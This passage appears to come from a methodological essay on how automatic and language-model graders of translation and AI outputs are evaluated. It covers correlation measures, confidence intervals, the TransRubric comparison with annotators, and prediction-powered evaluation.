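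Other evaluations still use older measures. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar task for speech, computes tau-b within each source segment, so tau-b can be undefined for some segments. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) uses a pairwise accuracy that counts ties but does not calibrate a threshold, so its figures are not comparable with WMT's.

### What studies of language-model graders report

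Confidence intervals are still uncommon in this work, and where one appears it often belongs to a different quantity from the headline coefficient:

| Evaluation | Human grades | Measure | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | mostly 0–100 | calibrated pairwise accuracy | ranks from permutation tests |
| Garland and Berger | error-free or not | phi and AUC | 95% interval for the AUC |
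| *Hy-MT3*, WMT26 data | 0–100 | PDP | none |
| *Hy-MT3*, own annotators | 0–100 | pairwise accuracy | none |

Ranks from significance tests are a poor substitute for confidence intervals. Lavie and colleagues start a new rank whenever a grader differs significantly from any grader in the current one, and they note that this can put two statistically indistinguishable graders in different ranks. Ranks also don't measure how much a grader's score might change on new segments.

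The last row of the table gives enough detail to calculate an interval. Tencent's team compared TransRubric, its language-model grader, with ten professional annotators on 217 source texts with three translations each, which makes 651 pairs. TransRubric agreed with the expert standard on 390 pairs (59.91%) and ranked fourth of the eleven raters. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be 56% to 64%. But the three pairs from each source text share translations. If TransRubric always got all three right or all three wrong, the sample would amount to 217 observations and the interval would be 53% to 66%. The correct width is probably between these two, and calculating it would require the accuracy for each source text.

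The three annotators above TransRubric were ahead by nine pairs, three pairs and one pair. Its fourth place is therefore close to meaningless, though its lead over the average annotator, at 54.7%, is more substantial. (The experts built the standard by revising the annotators' own scores, which may have favoured the humans.)

When a study gives an interval for rho, readers can sometimes work out how it was calculated. For example, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports a rho of 0.303 with an interval from 0.194 to 0.405. On the Fisher scale, the limits are 0.116 below the estimate and 0.117 above it. This near-symmetry suggests that the interval came from a formula on that scale rather than a bootstrap. The textbook variance 1/(n − 3) would give an interval this wide with about 286 outputs, and the 1.06 shortcut would do so with about 303. If the number of graded outputs is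 close to either figure, the calculation almost certainly didn't account for ties, though this matters little when rho is this low.

### Correlation as the measure of a judge

Some critics object to correlation itself, or at least to the way evaluators pool their data. Dilanni and Deutsch give an example from the 2024 English–German data. Across all translations, the sentinel that uses only the source text had a Pearson correlation of 0.262 with human scores, compared with 0.142 for chrF. The sentinel gives every translation of a segment the same score, so its correlation comes entirely from predicting which segments are hard to translate.

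The coefficient for a judge of AI outputs can likewise come from ranking prompts by difficulty, which doesn't help choose the best of several answers to one prompt. The pooled coefficient is still the right one for estimating how often a model fails overall, because knowing which prompts are hard is useful for that.

This second use gives correlation a concrete meaning. *Prediction-powered* evaluation combines a few human grades with a large number of model grades, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) puts the practical question in its title. Suppose an evaluator wants the human pass rate, has human grades for n outputs, and can get model grades for as many more as needed. The evaluator takes the human pass rate in the sample and corrects it for the difference between the model's pass rate in the sample and in the whole pool. With the best weight on that correction,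 the variance of the estimate falls by the factor

1 − phi²

In the running example phi is 0.61, so 100 human grades combined with the model's are worth about 158 human grades alone. The 95% interval for phi, 0.34 to 0.78, corresponds to about 113 to 260 human grades. A judge that passes everything saves no human grading, whatever its pairwise accuracy. Phi is the right measure for this purpose even though unequal pass rates limit how high it can go, because that ceiling reflects a real limit on what a lenient judge's passes and fails can reveal.

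Researchers also use these measures to test whether automatic graders are now as good as people. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) ranks human annotators alongside metrics, using WMT's measures from 2024. The answer can depend heavily on the measure. Dilanni and Deutsch took two further rounds of human ratings of the 2023 English–German translations and ranked them among the metrics. The human ratings came 5th and 8th under calibrated accuracy, which suggests that several metrics outperformed the humans, but 1st and 2nd under PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch count this in PDP's favour because they assume that humans are the better raters. Anyone who accepts PDP for that reason cannot use it to test that assumption.
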